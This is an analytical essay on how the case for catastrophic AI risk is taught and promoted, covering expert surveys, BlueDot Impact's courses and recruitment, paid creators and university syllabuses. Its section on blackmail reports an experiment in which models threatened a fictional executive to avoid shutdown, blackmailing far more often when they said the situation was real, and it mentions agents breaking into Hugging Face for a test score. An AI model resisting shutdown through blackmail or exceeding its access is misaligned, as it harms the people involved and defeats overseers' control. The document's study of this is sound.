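The remaining disagreements are over definitions. The dispute between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence, is typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could make the failures of other systems recoverable, and whether the history of technology is any guide when there may be no second chance.

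These are disagreements about steps 3 to 5. Using "will" in those steps presents one side's prediction as fact. The study also gives some support to the view that the subject is teachable, because research can narrow a disagreement about causes more easily than one about values.

The method has limits. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and most of the paired speakers never spoke to each other, so they had no chance to clear up misunderstandings. Speakers often left their values unstated, so the models filled in the gaps. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 reasoning chains they checked. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months. That project reached the same diagnosis, but the experts' views barely converged.

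*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers another explanation, that many doubters don't know the literature. The survey went mostly to people who had written conference papers, and about a tenth of the recipients, 111 people, responded. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so knowing the idea accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Some respondents may also have learned about the idea because they were already worried about AI. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also paid for the survey.

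The earlier figure of 21 per cent for experts who had heard of instrumental convergence comes from the survey's abstract and is wrong. In the detailed results, 21 per cent knew the idea fairly well or well, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Many more than 21 per cent may therefore have heard of it, though most could not have explained it.

The headline result, that more than three-quarters thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, also needs context. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because someone can think a danger deserves attention and also think that the people warning about it most loudly exaggerate it.

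Academic authors can also present contested premises as settled. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues, whose study Weiss-Blatt's newsletter discussed, searched two large databases for articles on existential risk from AI. They found 233 and kept 81 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of them read each remaining article. They report that many authors treat AI as a competitor of humanity whose abilities simply keep growing, that a considerable proportion assume it will become conscious or self-aware, and that almost none discuss the chips, money, power stations and politics its development depends on. Bareis and colleagues also object to the widespread habit of attaching probabilities to such futures, because numbers make a guess look objective.

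The review's complaint about missing constraints is fair for any introduction that goes from today's chatbots to superintelligence without mentioning limits such as electricity supply. The complaint about consciousness matters less here, because Carlsmith's systems have to plan and understand how power would help their plans, but they do not have to feel anything. The review uses "many" and "a considerable proportion" without giving counts, so readers cannot tell how common each fault is. It also judges how authors argue, and a conclusion may be true even if most of its supporters argue for it badly. Since the search took place in 2024, the review does not cover the incidents of 2026.

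### "The median author estimated a 5% chance"

*Why we run our AI safety courses* (Jones, 2024), a page that BlueDot Impact published for its participants, uses mostly careful wording. It calls transformative AI "a realistic possibility within 10 years" and says misalignment "can lead to" a loss of control. To show that the danger is worth working on, Jones then writes that the median author at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, "estimated a 5% chance of human extinction level risk from AI".

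The figure comes from AI Impacts's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Jones's "extinction level" is a fair paraphrase of the question, provided readers realise that it includes futures in which people survive without power. "The median author" is less accurate, because the median covers only those who replied.

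A median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. Half the respondents gave 5 per cent or less, but the mean is much higher because some gave very large figures. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. Jones does say that estimates vary, "pretty much spanning from 0.01% to 99.99%", but in a footnote to the previous sentence. A reader of the main text alone would learn that the typical researcher says 5 per cent, but nothing about the disagreement.

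In *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction because people could not control AI. The claim was based on the 2022 AI Impacts survey. In 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents had answered that question. AI Impacts had put it to only some of them by design, and the much larger 2023 survey has mostly resolved the concern about the small number of responses.

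The worry about who replies is more serious. For the newest edition, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. If researchers who fear AI are more willing to answer a survey about its future, the risk estimates will be too high. They could also be too low. AI Impacts says the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less at those venues than they used to. It accepts that the respondents do not represent all AI experts.

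Another objection is that no one knows how to work out such a probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that there is no standard method and that each figure reflects one person's judgement about timing, alignment and government. It also warns that even experts' judgements may be unreliable on a risk without precedent. The 56-year gap between the answers to two similar AI Impacts questions about automation is a good reason to suspect that many respondents had no firm opinion before they were asked.

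The new edition appeared in September 2026, but AI Impacts had collected the answers in December 2024, the month in which Jones published his page. The median for extinction or severe disempowerment had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Updating Jones's sentence would therefore make it more alarming. A fuller version might read:

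In late 2024, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something about as bad. Roughly one in ten of those invited replied. About half of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more and the rest put it lower, but nobody knows how accurate such guesses are.

The answer also depends heavily on whom one asks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which used a slightly altered question, found that audience members surveyed before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI put the chance at 50.5 per cent on average. People with strong views are more likely to attend such events. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Irving put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind,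 put it at no less than 10 per cent. According to SMARTmania, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, went further, writing that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with him and that Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. These people are informed and their alarm is worth reporting, but their statements do not show what most people who build AI believe. An introduction that quotes Coxon should say so.

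### Blackmail "on its own"

In another popular story, an AI model learned to blackmail people "on its own". The story comes from experiments at Anthropic, described most fully in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They gave a model control of a fictional company's email system and the goal of advancing American industry. From the emails, the model found that an executive was going to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon, because the company's goals had changed, and that he was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but in 96 per cent of runs Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

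The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a blackmail rate of 96 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a rate of 80 per cent. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost never resorted to blackmail.

"Learned" is wrong, because the model did not acquire anything during the test. It already knew what blackmail was because people have written about it for centuries. "On its own" is half right. The model chose blackmail without instructions, but the researchers supplied the secret, the threat and the deadline, and deliberately closed off most other ways for the model to reach its goal. They knew of no case in which a model had done this in real use. The short version omits all of this, as well as the most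 awkward result, which is that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

In her review of *The AI Doc*, Weiss-Blatt stresses that the researchers engineered the result. They did, and viewers ought to know it. But car crash tests are also staged, and nobody dismisses their findings for that reason. An account that stops at the contrived set-up leaves out that comparison runs showed the threat and the conflict made the difference, and that models from rival companies did the same thing.

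The experiment supports a modest part of step 3: developers had trained these models to be helpful and harmless, and under enough pressure most of them did not behave that way. It provides little evidence about how often such situations occur. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence on that point because the target was a real company, although the agents there were seeking a test score and nobody had threatened to replace them.

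## Do the courses serve recruitment?

BlueDot Impact says openly that it recruits. It describes itself on its home page as "building the workforce that protects humanity", and writes in a job advert that its goal "isn't just to educate people" but to get them working on the most important problems. *Startup studio*, its plan for helping people found new projects, estimates that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and argues for 100,000 by 2030. In "Start Contributing", the last unit of *AGI Strategy*, participants choose a focus and make a plan.

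Participants hear about this aim too. On the page that BlueDot Impact published for them in 2024, Jones says they could help reduce catastrophic risk and adds, "That's why you're taking this course". Some of them presumably had other reasons, such as wanting to find out whether the risk is real. Jones also says the courses mostly leave out discrimination, scams and disinformation because he thinks more people already work on those harms, society recovers from them more easily, and other courses cover them.

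BlueDot Impact also pays people to change careers. Its *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000, and the 84 awarded so far total $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each on average. Applicants don't need to have taken a course, but they must explain how their work could help reduce catastrophic risks from AI or biological threats. Someone who wanted to spend six months looking for mistakes in the six-step argument could try to make that case, but would probably find it harder than someone who wanted to test models.

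The courses do serve recruitment, if that means steering people towards a career. BlueDot Impact measures its success in jobs, and its main course ends with a career plan. By 2025 it had received $35 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in Weiss-Blatt's funding totals.

The courses seem less aimed at recruiting people to a belief, because an organisation that wanted to convert doubters would admit them. In BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* (2026), Li-Lian Ang writes that BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants and looks for people who are already taking action. She directs anyone who hasn't thought seriously about the risks to the short beginners' course first. An earlier page, BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot’s courses?*, described the courses as "tailored for those who recognise the potential risks". *AGI Strategy* therefore probably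 converts fewer people than a critic might suppose, but this selection also leaves fewer doubters to argue with the other participants.

### Who counts the graduates

BlueDot Impact has published several figures for graduates who enter the field. Its own staff produced all of them.

| People covered | Result reported | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 342 people offered places on the 2022 alignment course | 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety by 2024 | Staff checked online profiles and surveyed former participants |
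| About 5,000 people trained by 2025 | About 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | None given |
| Graduates, from a total of more than 10,000 people trained by 2026 | 25 per cent in "impactful roles" within six months | None given |

The oldest figure is the most informative. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 18 of the 342 people were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and the number later rose by 105 to 123. (BlueDot Impact gives the final share as 37 per cent, but 123 out of 342 is 36 per cent.) Of the 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot Impact's staff judged that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

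By that estimate, the course added at most 20 people to the field, or about 6 per cent of those offered places. It cost about £440 per student, or roughly £7,500 for each person added, which is cheap if their work is useful. But 103 of the 123 were already in the field or hoping to join it, so the course mostly helped people who had already chosen the field. Some of the 85 may have been less decided than they sounded, since applicants have a reason to sound keen.

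The current figure of 25 per cent is much harder to interpret. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that BlueDot Impact published no definition of "impactful roles", no denominator and no method. A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, but BlueDot Impact's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in a 2026 podcast listed on its blog that only two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. Either "impactful roles" include many jobs outside that group, such as biosecurity, or the 25 per cent applies to only some of the people trained, or BlueDot Impact's graduates make up most of the field.

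Admissions also affect the result. Ang tells applicants to ask themselves, "Will I act on this fully within six months?" BlueDot Impact then reports how many graduates found a role within six months. A course that selected people this way could have a good figure even if it taught them nothing. Thomas-Walters notes that Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the courses, made a similar point in 2024. Bernardi said that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so organisers can't know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

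### Money for student groups

In a 2023 article on university groups, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, The Washington Post reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing a "pipeline of talent" to work against rogue AI. That total includes funding for think tanks, prizes and YouTube channels, so much of it did not go to students. A new fellowship paid undergraduate group leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half, including Harvard and MIT, and many had leaders on this fellowship.

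A student leader who came to doubt the argument for catastrophe would have had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The Post did not report any case of this.

At Stanford, Gabriel Mukobi planned to recruit a broad group of students and "funnel" the most promising towards work in the field. His published plan said the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. This is damaging because professors who rejected the argument were among the people best placed to tell students what was wrong with it. When Mukobi advertised his seminar by email, he mentioned human extinction and free bubble tea but not effective altruism, the movement the subject came from.

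The same foundation, Open Philanthropy, also funded a sceptic. In 2018 Paul Edwards, a fellow at Stanford, began working with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine there, on a class for first-year students about threats to human survival, including AI. Open Philanthropy gave them more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on existential risk. Luby seemed to find the arguments about AI persuasive. Edwards, who has studied nuclear war and climate change, thought too many people were involved in running the world's computers for AI to take them over, and said of such a takeover, "Not happening". Students in that class had a teacher on each side, which most cohort courses don't offer.

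Edwards also worried about where the students' reading came from. Authors posted drafts on shared forums and revised them after comments from other members, which was a kind of peer review. He liked how readable the results were but thought outside academics had no part in checking them.

### Paid creators

Sponsored videos raise a different problem from courses because people apply to join *AGI Strategy*, whereas someone scrolling through videos may not have been looking for material on AI risk. The evidence about creators is therefore of little use for judging what courses teach.

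In April 2026 The Washington Post reported on groups that pay or train creators to talk about AI, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer printed as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. It describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output during that time to AI's effects on society. The rule did not require them to reach a particular conclusion. A video about automation at work would count, and the rule, read literally, would also allow one arguing that AI won't kill anyone.

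The organisers had other ways of influencing what creators said. When choosing the second group of 14 fellows, they looked for "past AI safety engagement" among other qualities, according to *Meet the fellows*. The founders reported in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that most of the first 11 fellows received funding or contracts after the programme from organisations including FLI, the campaign group ControlAI and BlueDot Impact. A creator who hoped for one of those contracts had a reason not to make the sceptical video, even though the rule allowed it.

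Organisers and campaigners in this area mostly measure attention. Mox, one of the groups behind Frame, estimated in an early plan for a creator fellowship that each dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 minutes of viewing, and called this "attention arbitrage". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said his film about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views. Measuring success by views rewards that change, whether or not the new title describes the experiment more fairly.

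Creators who accept sponsorship do not always share the sponsor's beliefs. Hank Green, whose channel SciShow ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views, and he had interviewed critics of AI hype on his other channel without a sponsor.

Courses and creators share some funders. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists $803,000 in 11 Media Grants for journalists, writers and creators, out of $12.6 million awarded in total. A newcomer might therefore watch a video and then take a course without knowing that BlueDot Impact had paid for both. Weiss-Blatt's research into shared donors helps expose the mistake of treating the two as independent warnings.

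### How opinion narrows without a plan

In July 2026 nearly 60 creators moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley for a month-long bootcamp. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, each fellow had to post one short video a day on any subject, provided it wasn't carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, paid for part of the programme, but the organisers kept telling fellows that they did not have to mention AI. One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, said that a fellowship becomes an "indoctrination camp" by accident unless its organisers try very hard to prevent it. He would have encouraged anyone who wanted to make a video arguing against taking extinction risk seriously.

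Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one like that. (Transformer's publisher also runs a fellowship, for journalists who cover AI.) Fernandez suspected that fellows who thought he and his co-founder were cool would want to agree with them. Another possible cause is that people who think the danger is silly seldom spend a month living with people who fear it. The reporter's observation doesn't show which of these mattered more.

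When the people who stay in a group differ from those who leave, the resulting distortion is called a selection effect. It can produce agreement even when nobody pressures anyone. Suppose a course persuades 50 of its 100 students that AI could cause a catastrophe. Ten of those 50 (20 per cent) later become facilitators, but only one of the other 50 (2 per cent) does. Ten of the eleven new facilitators then accept the argument, although the students were evenly split.

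Few people want to spend their evenings teaching about a danger they don't believe in, so the next group of students will most likely have a convinced facilitator, even though nobody in this example turned a sceptic away. Those students may reasonably but wrongly conclude that nearly everyone who studies the subject ends up convinced.

The result also depends little on how persuasive the course is. If it had persuaded only 20 of the 100 students, four of them would have become facilitators, along with one or two of the other 80, so most facilitators would still be believers. The proportion of facilitators who are convinced is therefore poor evidence for the argument they teach.

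The imbalance could stay the same from one round to the next. If the next course also persuades half its students and the same shares go on to facilitate, ten of the next eleven facilitators will again be convinced. The imbalance grows only if convinced facilitators persuade more students than a mixed group would, or make doubters less willing to stay. Some of the field's own critics describe deference in reading groups, which could make the imbalance grow.

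BlueDot Impact's hiring probably adds to the selection. Its job advert, *Facilitator*, asks for "commitment to the mission", experience in the field and the ability to spot talented participants, and offers $250 a session. *Running versions of BlueDot Impact’s courses (2026)* also invites people who run its courses locally to report "standout participants". A facilitator looking for future colleagues may value enthusiasm more than a good objection. But the advert also asks for people who can encourage productive debate, and rules out anyone "unable to challenge participants". Someone could be committed to making AI safe and still reject step 4, though few such people are likely to apply.

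In *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (Into AI Safety, 2025), Ang, who works at BlueDot Impact, discussed how the organisation tries to reduce elitism and echo chambers. A simple remedy would be to recruit a few facilitators who doubt the argument and pay them enough to make up for their weaker motivation to teach it. In the invented example, four more sceptics would reduce the convinced share from ten in eleven to two in three.

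### Public health and other training with a mission

The best defence of the courses is that they disclose their purpose and that students choose them. From the start, *Announcing BlueDot Impact* stated the organisation's aim of increasing the number of people who work on pressing problems "in an informed way", and promised that participants would engage critically with the literature. The materials are free online, so people can read them without joining anything. One course is described as a "launchpad for your AI safety career", so students can't easily complain that it leads to careers in AI safety.

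This defence justifies the courses' aim better than their premises. An applicant may know that a course is meant to recruit workers without knowing how many informed people doubt that the work is needed. Her consent to career advice doesn't show that the course has described the danger accurately.

Other professions also train people for a mission. Schools of public health want their graduates to prevent disease, and a government that pays to train epidemiologists will count how many take up posts. Few people would call this indoctrination. Public health also prepares for dangers that have not yet occurred. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told the Post in 2023 that people had considered pandemics theoretical too, until the coronavirus appeared.

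The comparison holds for the purpose of the training and for much of its content. People can learn to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to stop thieves from copying it, without believing it will seize power. BlueDot Impact also teaches biosecurity, with a similar mix of courses, grants and career help, and critics rarely object to that.

The pandemic comparison holds less well for the premise. Pandemics had killed tens of millions of people long before 2020, so public health teachers could point to real deaths even when politicians weren't interested. Steps 3 to 5 of the argument for catastrophe are predictions about systems that don't yet exist. Levine's example shows that a neglected danger can be real, but many neglected dangers never arrive, and the people who trained for those are rarely remembered.

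Public health students also meet more people who have no stake in recruiting them. Many study at universities, where they learn from researchers whose published work is open to outside criticism. BlueDot Impact writes its courses, chooses who takes them, hires the facilitators, makes the grants and introduces graduates to employers. A university might do several of these things too, but a student who falls out with one teacher there can usually find another.

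The two fields also differ in how they evaluate their programmes. None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who had not taken part. A commenter with a background in global health called this borderline neglectful, and said that people in global health would want stronger evidence than participants' own opinions before spending millions of dollars on a programme. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship, replied that nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term. That is true, but evaluators can observe whether former participants have jobs. Kidd also argued that MATS aims to get people into the field faster, as well as to bring in people who would otherwise have stayed away. An evaluator could measure any gain in speed by comparing how long similar people took to find work with and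 without the programme.

### What would show harm

A course does not harm people by persuading them with good arguments. Signs of harm would include doubters leaving at higher rates than believers, doubters hiding their opinions to stay, and graduates being unable to explain the best objections to what they now believe.

Nobody appears to have published dropout rates broken down by participants' views on AI risk. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer*, an announcement from a network of local courses, reports that 63 per cent of earlier participants finished and that satisfaction was 8.9 out of 10, but it does not give the views of those who did not finish.

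That gap matters because an overall completion rate can hide a large difference. Suppose another invented course starts with 50 believers and 50 doubters, and 40 believers and 23 doubters finish. The overall completion rate is 63 per cent. The share of believers has also risen, from 50 per cent of those who started to 63 per cent of those who finished, although nobody has changed their mind. If the organisers surveyed everyone at the start but only finishers at the end, they might mistake this rise for persuasion.

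BlueDot Impact could easily check whether this happens on its own courses. It already reads applications, records who attends each meeting and asks participants to tick off the readings. It would only need to ask applicants how likely they thought each of the six steps was, ask again at the end, and follow up with those who left. Their reasons would matter as much as their number. A doubter may leave because she thinks the danger is small and would rather spend the 25 hours on something else, which is not the course's fault. It would be more worrying if she left because her group treated her questions as a failure to understand.

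To measure the course's own effect on people's opinions, BlueDot Impact would also need to compare participants with similar people who don't take it. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, because the two groups are probably similar. She wants to use this comparison to measure effects on careers, with most of the data coming from past application scores and public job profiles. Researchers could also survey both groups about the six steps. Many programmes have few applicants near the cutoff, so several would probably have to pool their results, and applicants may need to consent to this new use of their data.

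Kidd objected to admitting fellows by lottery, arguing that AGI may be only a few years away and no cohort should be worse than it could be. Thomas-Walters answered that her own design uses past admissions decisions, so it would not change who gets in. After reading her audit, ML4Good, which also trains people in AI safety, published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. It said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

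## How can a course teach the objections?

University teachers are better placed than BlueDot Impact to treat the case for AI risk as an open question, because nobody judges them by how many students go on to work in AI safety. Several have tried to include disagreement in their courses, with mixed results. Some still chose nearly all their readings from one side, and others paired a strong text on one side with an outdated text on the other. This is partly because good criticism of the argument for catastrophe is hard to find.

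### A philosophy course in New York

In autumn 2023 Eleni Angelou taught a course on AI risk for the philosophy department of Queens College, City University of New York. She posted her plan in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* and asked for feedback. She expected her students to know nothing about AI, and some to know little philosophy. She didn't want to copy the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, so she combined AI safety with philosophy and with science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. She still planned to recommend the Fundamentals course near the end of term, because she hoped some students would consider a career in AI safety research.

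The course lasted 15 weeks. Students spent the first three on how AI works and what current models could do, and the next four on existential risk, superintelligence and cooperation between people and machines. In weeks 8 and 9 they studied instrumental convergence, the orthogonality thesis (which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal), and how a system might learn human values. They then spent two weeks on consciousness and the singularity (a runaway growth in machine intelligence), and two on the ethics of risky technology and of future generations. The last two weeks covered technical and political remedies.

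This order is useful because students had some idea of how a model learns before they read the argument that AI might end humanity, so they could ask whether that argument fits the technology. But they read Bostrom on instrumental convergence alongside a defence of the orthogonality thesis, and no required text that week contained an objection to either.

Angelou required 34 readings and videos, four of them by Bostrom. None appears to directly rebut any of the six steps. The closest are by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people need intelligent tools, not artificial conscious agents, and by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who wrote about risk and responsibility. Another reading applies to AI the idea of a "normal accident", a failure that is bound to happen eventually in a complex system. So the readings on science and society mostly gave students further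 reasons to worry.

One reader of the plan asked whether students would hear that some people disagree "very vigorously" with it. This reader expected to side with Angelou at least 80 per cent of the time, but wanted students to be able to distinguish undisputed facts, claims Angelou was very confident of but some colleagues might think crazy, and her best guesses. Labelling claims this way takes a few seconds and no extra reading. A teacher could label "companies are spending heavily on AI agents" as an undisputed fact, and "some agents will try to take power from humanity" as either a confident but disputed claim or a best guess.

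Others suggested specific texts, and one wanted articles and tweets by Yann LeCun "peppered throughout", along with a Nature editorial against worrying about an AI doomsday. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *I designed an AI safety course* proposed Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis for week 10. But another reader thought that having students reason about bad objections too often "feels like gloating".

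By spring 2025 the course was online, and students worked through it in their own time. In *Phil 122*, Angelou (2025) promised to examine the "possibility and likelihood" of an intelligence explosion, which allows for the conclusion that one is unlikely. Weekly self-reviews counted for 20 per cent of the grade and two exams for the rest. Without a live seminar, a student with doubts has less chance to hear a good objection from someone else, so the choice of readings matters more.

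### Harvard's first AI safety course

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, taught the university's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he told prospective students there was "a significant chance" of AI profoundly changing the world over the coming years and decades, a claim many sceptics would accept. The course required proficiency with proofs and probability (Barak, *AI Safety*, 2025). To apply, students replicated a study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts misbehaving in others. So they weren't beginners in machine learning, though some may have been new to the argument for catastrophe.

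According to *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, the first week's reading in Barak's course paired a sceptical text, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, with one that takes a contrasting view of AI's future, its risks and what to do about them. Barak might not have found this pairing if he had relied on advice from the field. One reader who answered his *Call for suggestions* proposed *AI 2027*, *The case for AGI by 2030* and four technical items, and predicted that many students would decide AGI was coming and want advice about their lives.

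In the course described in Barak's *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), students commented on the readings together online before each class, and Barak read the comments to see what they found confusing or problematic. A teacher who does this learns about doubts that a shy student would never raise in class. Each week a group also presented a small experiment, and some of these had failed. Such experiments let students check for themselves how easily a model's training goes wrong, which is part of step 3, though they can't settle whether AI will disempower humanity.

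Barak acknowledged a potential conflict of interest in teaching the subject while working for OpenAI, and said he was trying to include a range of speakers. By late September he had confirmed seven from outside OpenAI: three from Anthropic and one each from Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Including them guards against students hearing only OpenAI's view, but does less to help them judge whether the danger is real, because all seven worked for AI companies or for organisations that study AI's dangers.

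He called the course a "tasting menu", and time was short. One group exercise ran so long that he had to postpone a student experiment and skip some material. He also moved the part on catastrophic risks to mid-October. A teacher in that position can easily run out of time for a planned session on objections.

In the course evaluations that Harvard (2025) collected, 44 of 65 students responded, and 66 per cent of the 35 who gave an overall rating called the course excellent. One student complained that assigning 150 pages or more leads to skimming. The evaluations don't show whether students could explain Narayanan and Kapoor's position by December. To help other universities run a similar course, the head teaching assistant published the course materials and described how the staff ran it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*.

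### Sceptics on other university syllabuses

Whether AI is a normal technology has become a common question to open a course with or organise it around. Dan Williams spent two of the ten weeks of his 2025 Sussex course, *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, on whether AI is an unprecedented existential risk or simply another technology. Teachers with no room for another reading could recommend the 77-minute podcast episode on the question that he released in his newsletter, *Conspicuous Cognition*. A course of the same name at SUTD, a technical university in Singapore, contrasts the same two positions in its first week.

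Other teachers assign sceptics about machine intelligence. Stuart's (2026) University of York course, *Topics in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, lists Bostrom's 2012 paper on instrumental convergence in the same week as two sceptical texts. In one, from 1980, John Searle argues that a computer could follow rules for handling Chinese symbols perfectly without understanding Chinese. In the other, Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg contrast AI's predictions from past data with people's ability to form theories. All three texts are recommended rather than essential, so students who do only the essential reading will read none of them. Searle's argument also leaves most of step 1 unchallenged, because Carlsmith's systems need to plan well whether or not they understand anything in Searle's sense.

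Grant's University of Florida course *AI, Philosophy, and Society* (2026) pairs opposing texts on whether chatbots are intelligent. Microsoft researchers argue that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence, and Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argue that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. The pairing is lopsided because the sceptics were writing about an earlier, much weaker model. A student could conclude that progress had refuted the sceptics, but Marcus has made similar criticisms of later models.

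Grant doesn't pair the readings on catastrophe. For the classes on the singularity and on controlling AI, students read parts of one paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, but not his discussion of obstacles to a singularity. The course description includes this question about chatbots: "What can we do to stop them from destroying humanity?" The question assumes that they might, a claim philosophy students could be asked to doubt.

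### Why good criticism is hard to find

The comments on Angelou's plan also explain why a teacher might struggle to do better. One person cited notes by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had looked for a work arguing that superintelligence poses only ordinary risks that people know how to handle. He found nothing as deep as the best texts on the other side. Critics often treated the point as obvious or resorted to ridicule. He thought this wasn't so surprising, since "the sky is not falling" is not an obvious subject for a serious book.

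He recommended three short pieces instead: Anthony Zador and LeCun's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, David Krueger's list of rules of thumb that count against the case for existential risk, and Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The commenter pointed out that only the first was by real opponents, and that Krueger and Grace were more like AI safety people playing devil's advocate.

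Insiders have an advantage as critics because they know the argument well and rarely attack a version nobody holds. But a student who reads only Grace comes away thinking that even the critics take the danger seriously. HAI Lab (2025), a research group at Oxford, began a seminar with the chapter of *On Liberty* in which John Stuart Mill says that people must hear opponents' arguments from someone who believes them, not just from their own teachers. By that standard, Grace's essay is useful only as a supplement, and a teacher who assigns it should tell students where she works.

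Teachers have had at least one book-length critique to assign since 2022. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, argues that human intelligence arises from a complex system that nobody can model mathematically well enough for a computer to reproduce. A philosophy course called *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* assigns selections from it three weeks before Chalmers and Bostrom on existential risk. However, the book attacks step 1, where events have most weakened the sceptics' case. A teacher who wants an equally thorough attack on step 4 or 5 has to use articles.

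### Three texts and the replies to them

Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, published her counterarguments in 2022. She divides the case for catastrophe into three claims: that very capable AI systems will be goal-directed, that their goals will be bad for people, and that the future will therefore go badly. She looks for gaps in each, so her essay is relevant to steps 3, 4 and 5.

Her central point is that the argument relies on strong claims when only weaker versions of them may be true. For example, businesses will want AI systems that can pursue goals to some extent, but they may not want ones that pursue a single goal relentlessly. An AI system's values might differ from ours about as much as one person's differ from another's. People became powerful largely by cooperating and sharing knowledge, so being cleverer than any one person may not be enough for an AI system to defeat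 humanity. She also applies the argument to corporations, which are more capable than individuals and have goals that don't match everyone else's, yet have not destroyed humanity. A supporter of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people and need people to work for them. The comparison is a good one to give students because they have to say exactly which difference matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is the best available text by outsiders. It distinguishes inventing a method from using it across the economy, which takes much longer because organisations have to change how they work. They argue that poorly controlled AI will often make too many mistakes to be worth deploying, and that people can use audits, monitoring and limits on access to control systems they haven't perfectly aligned. They mainly dispute step 5, though their point about mistakes is also relevant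 to step 2.

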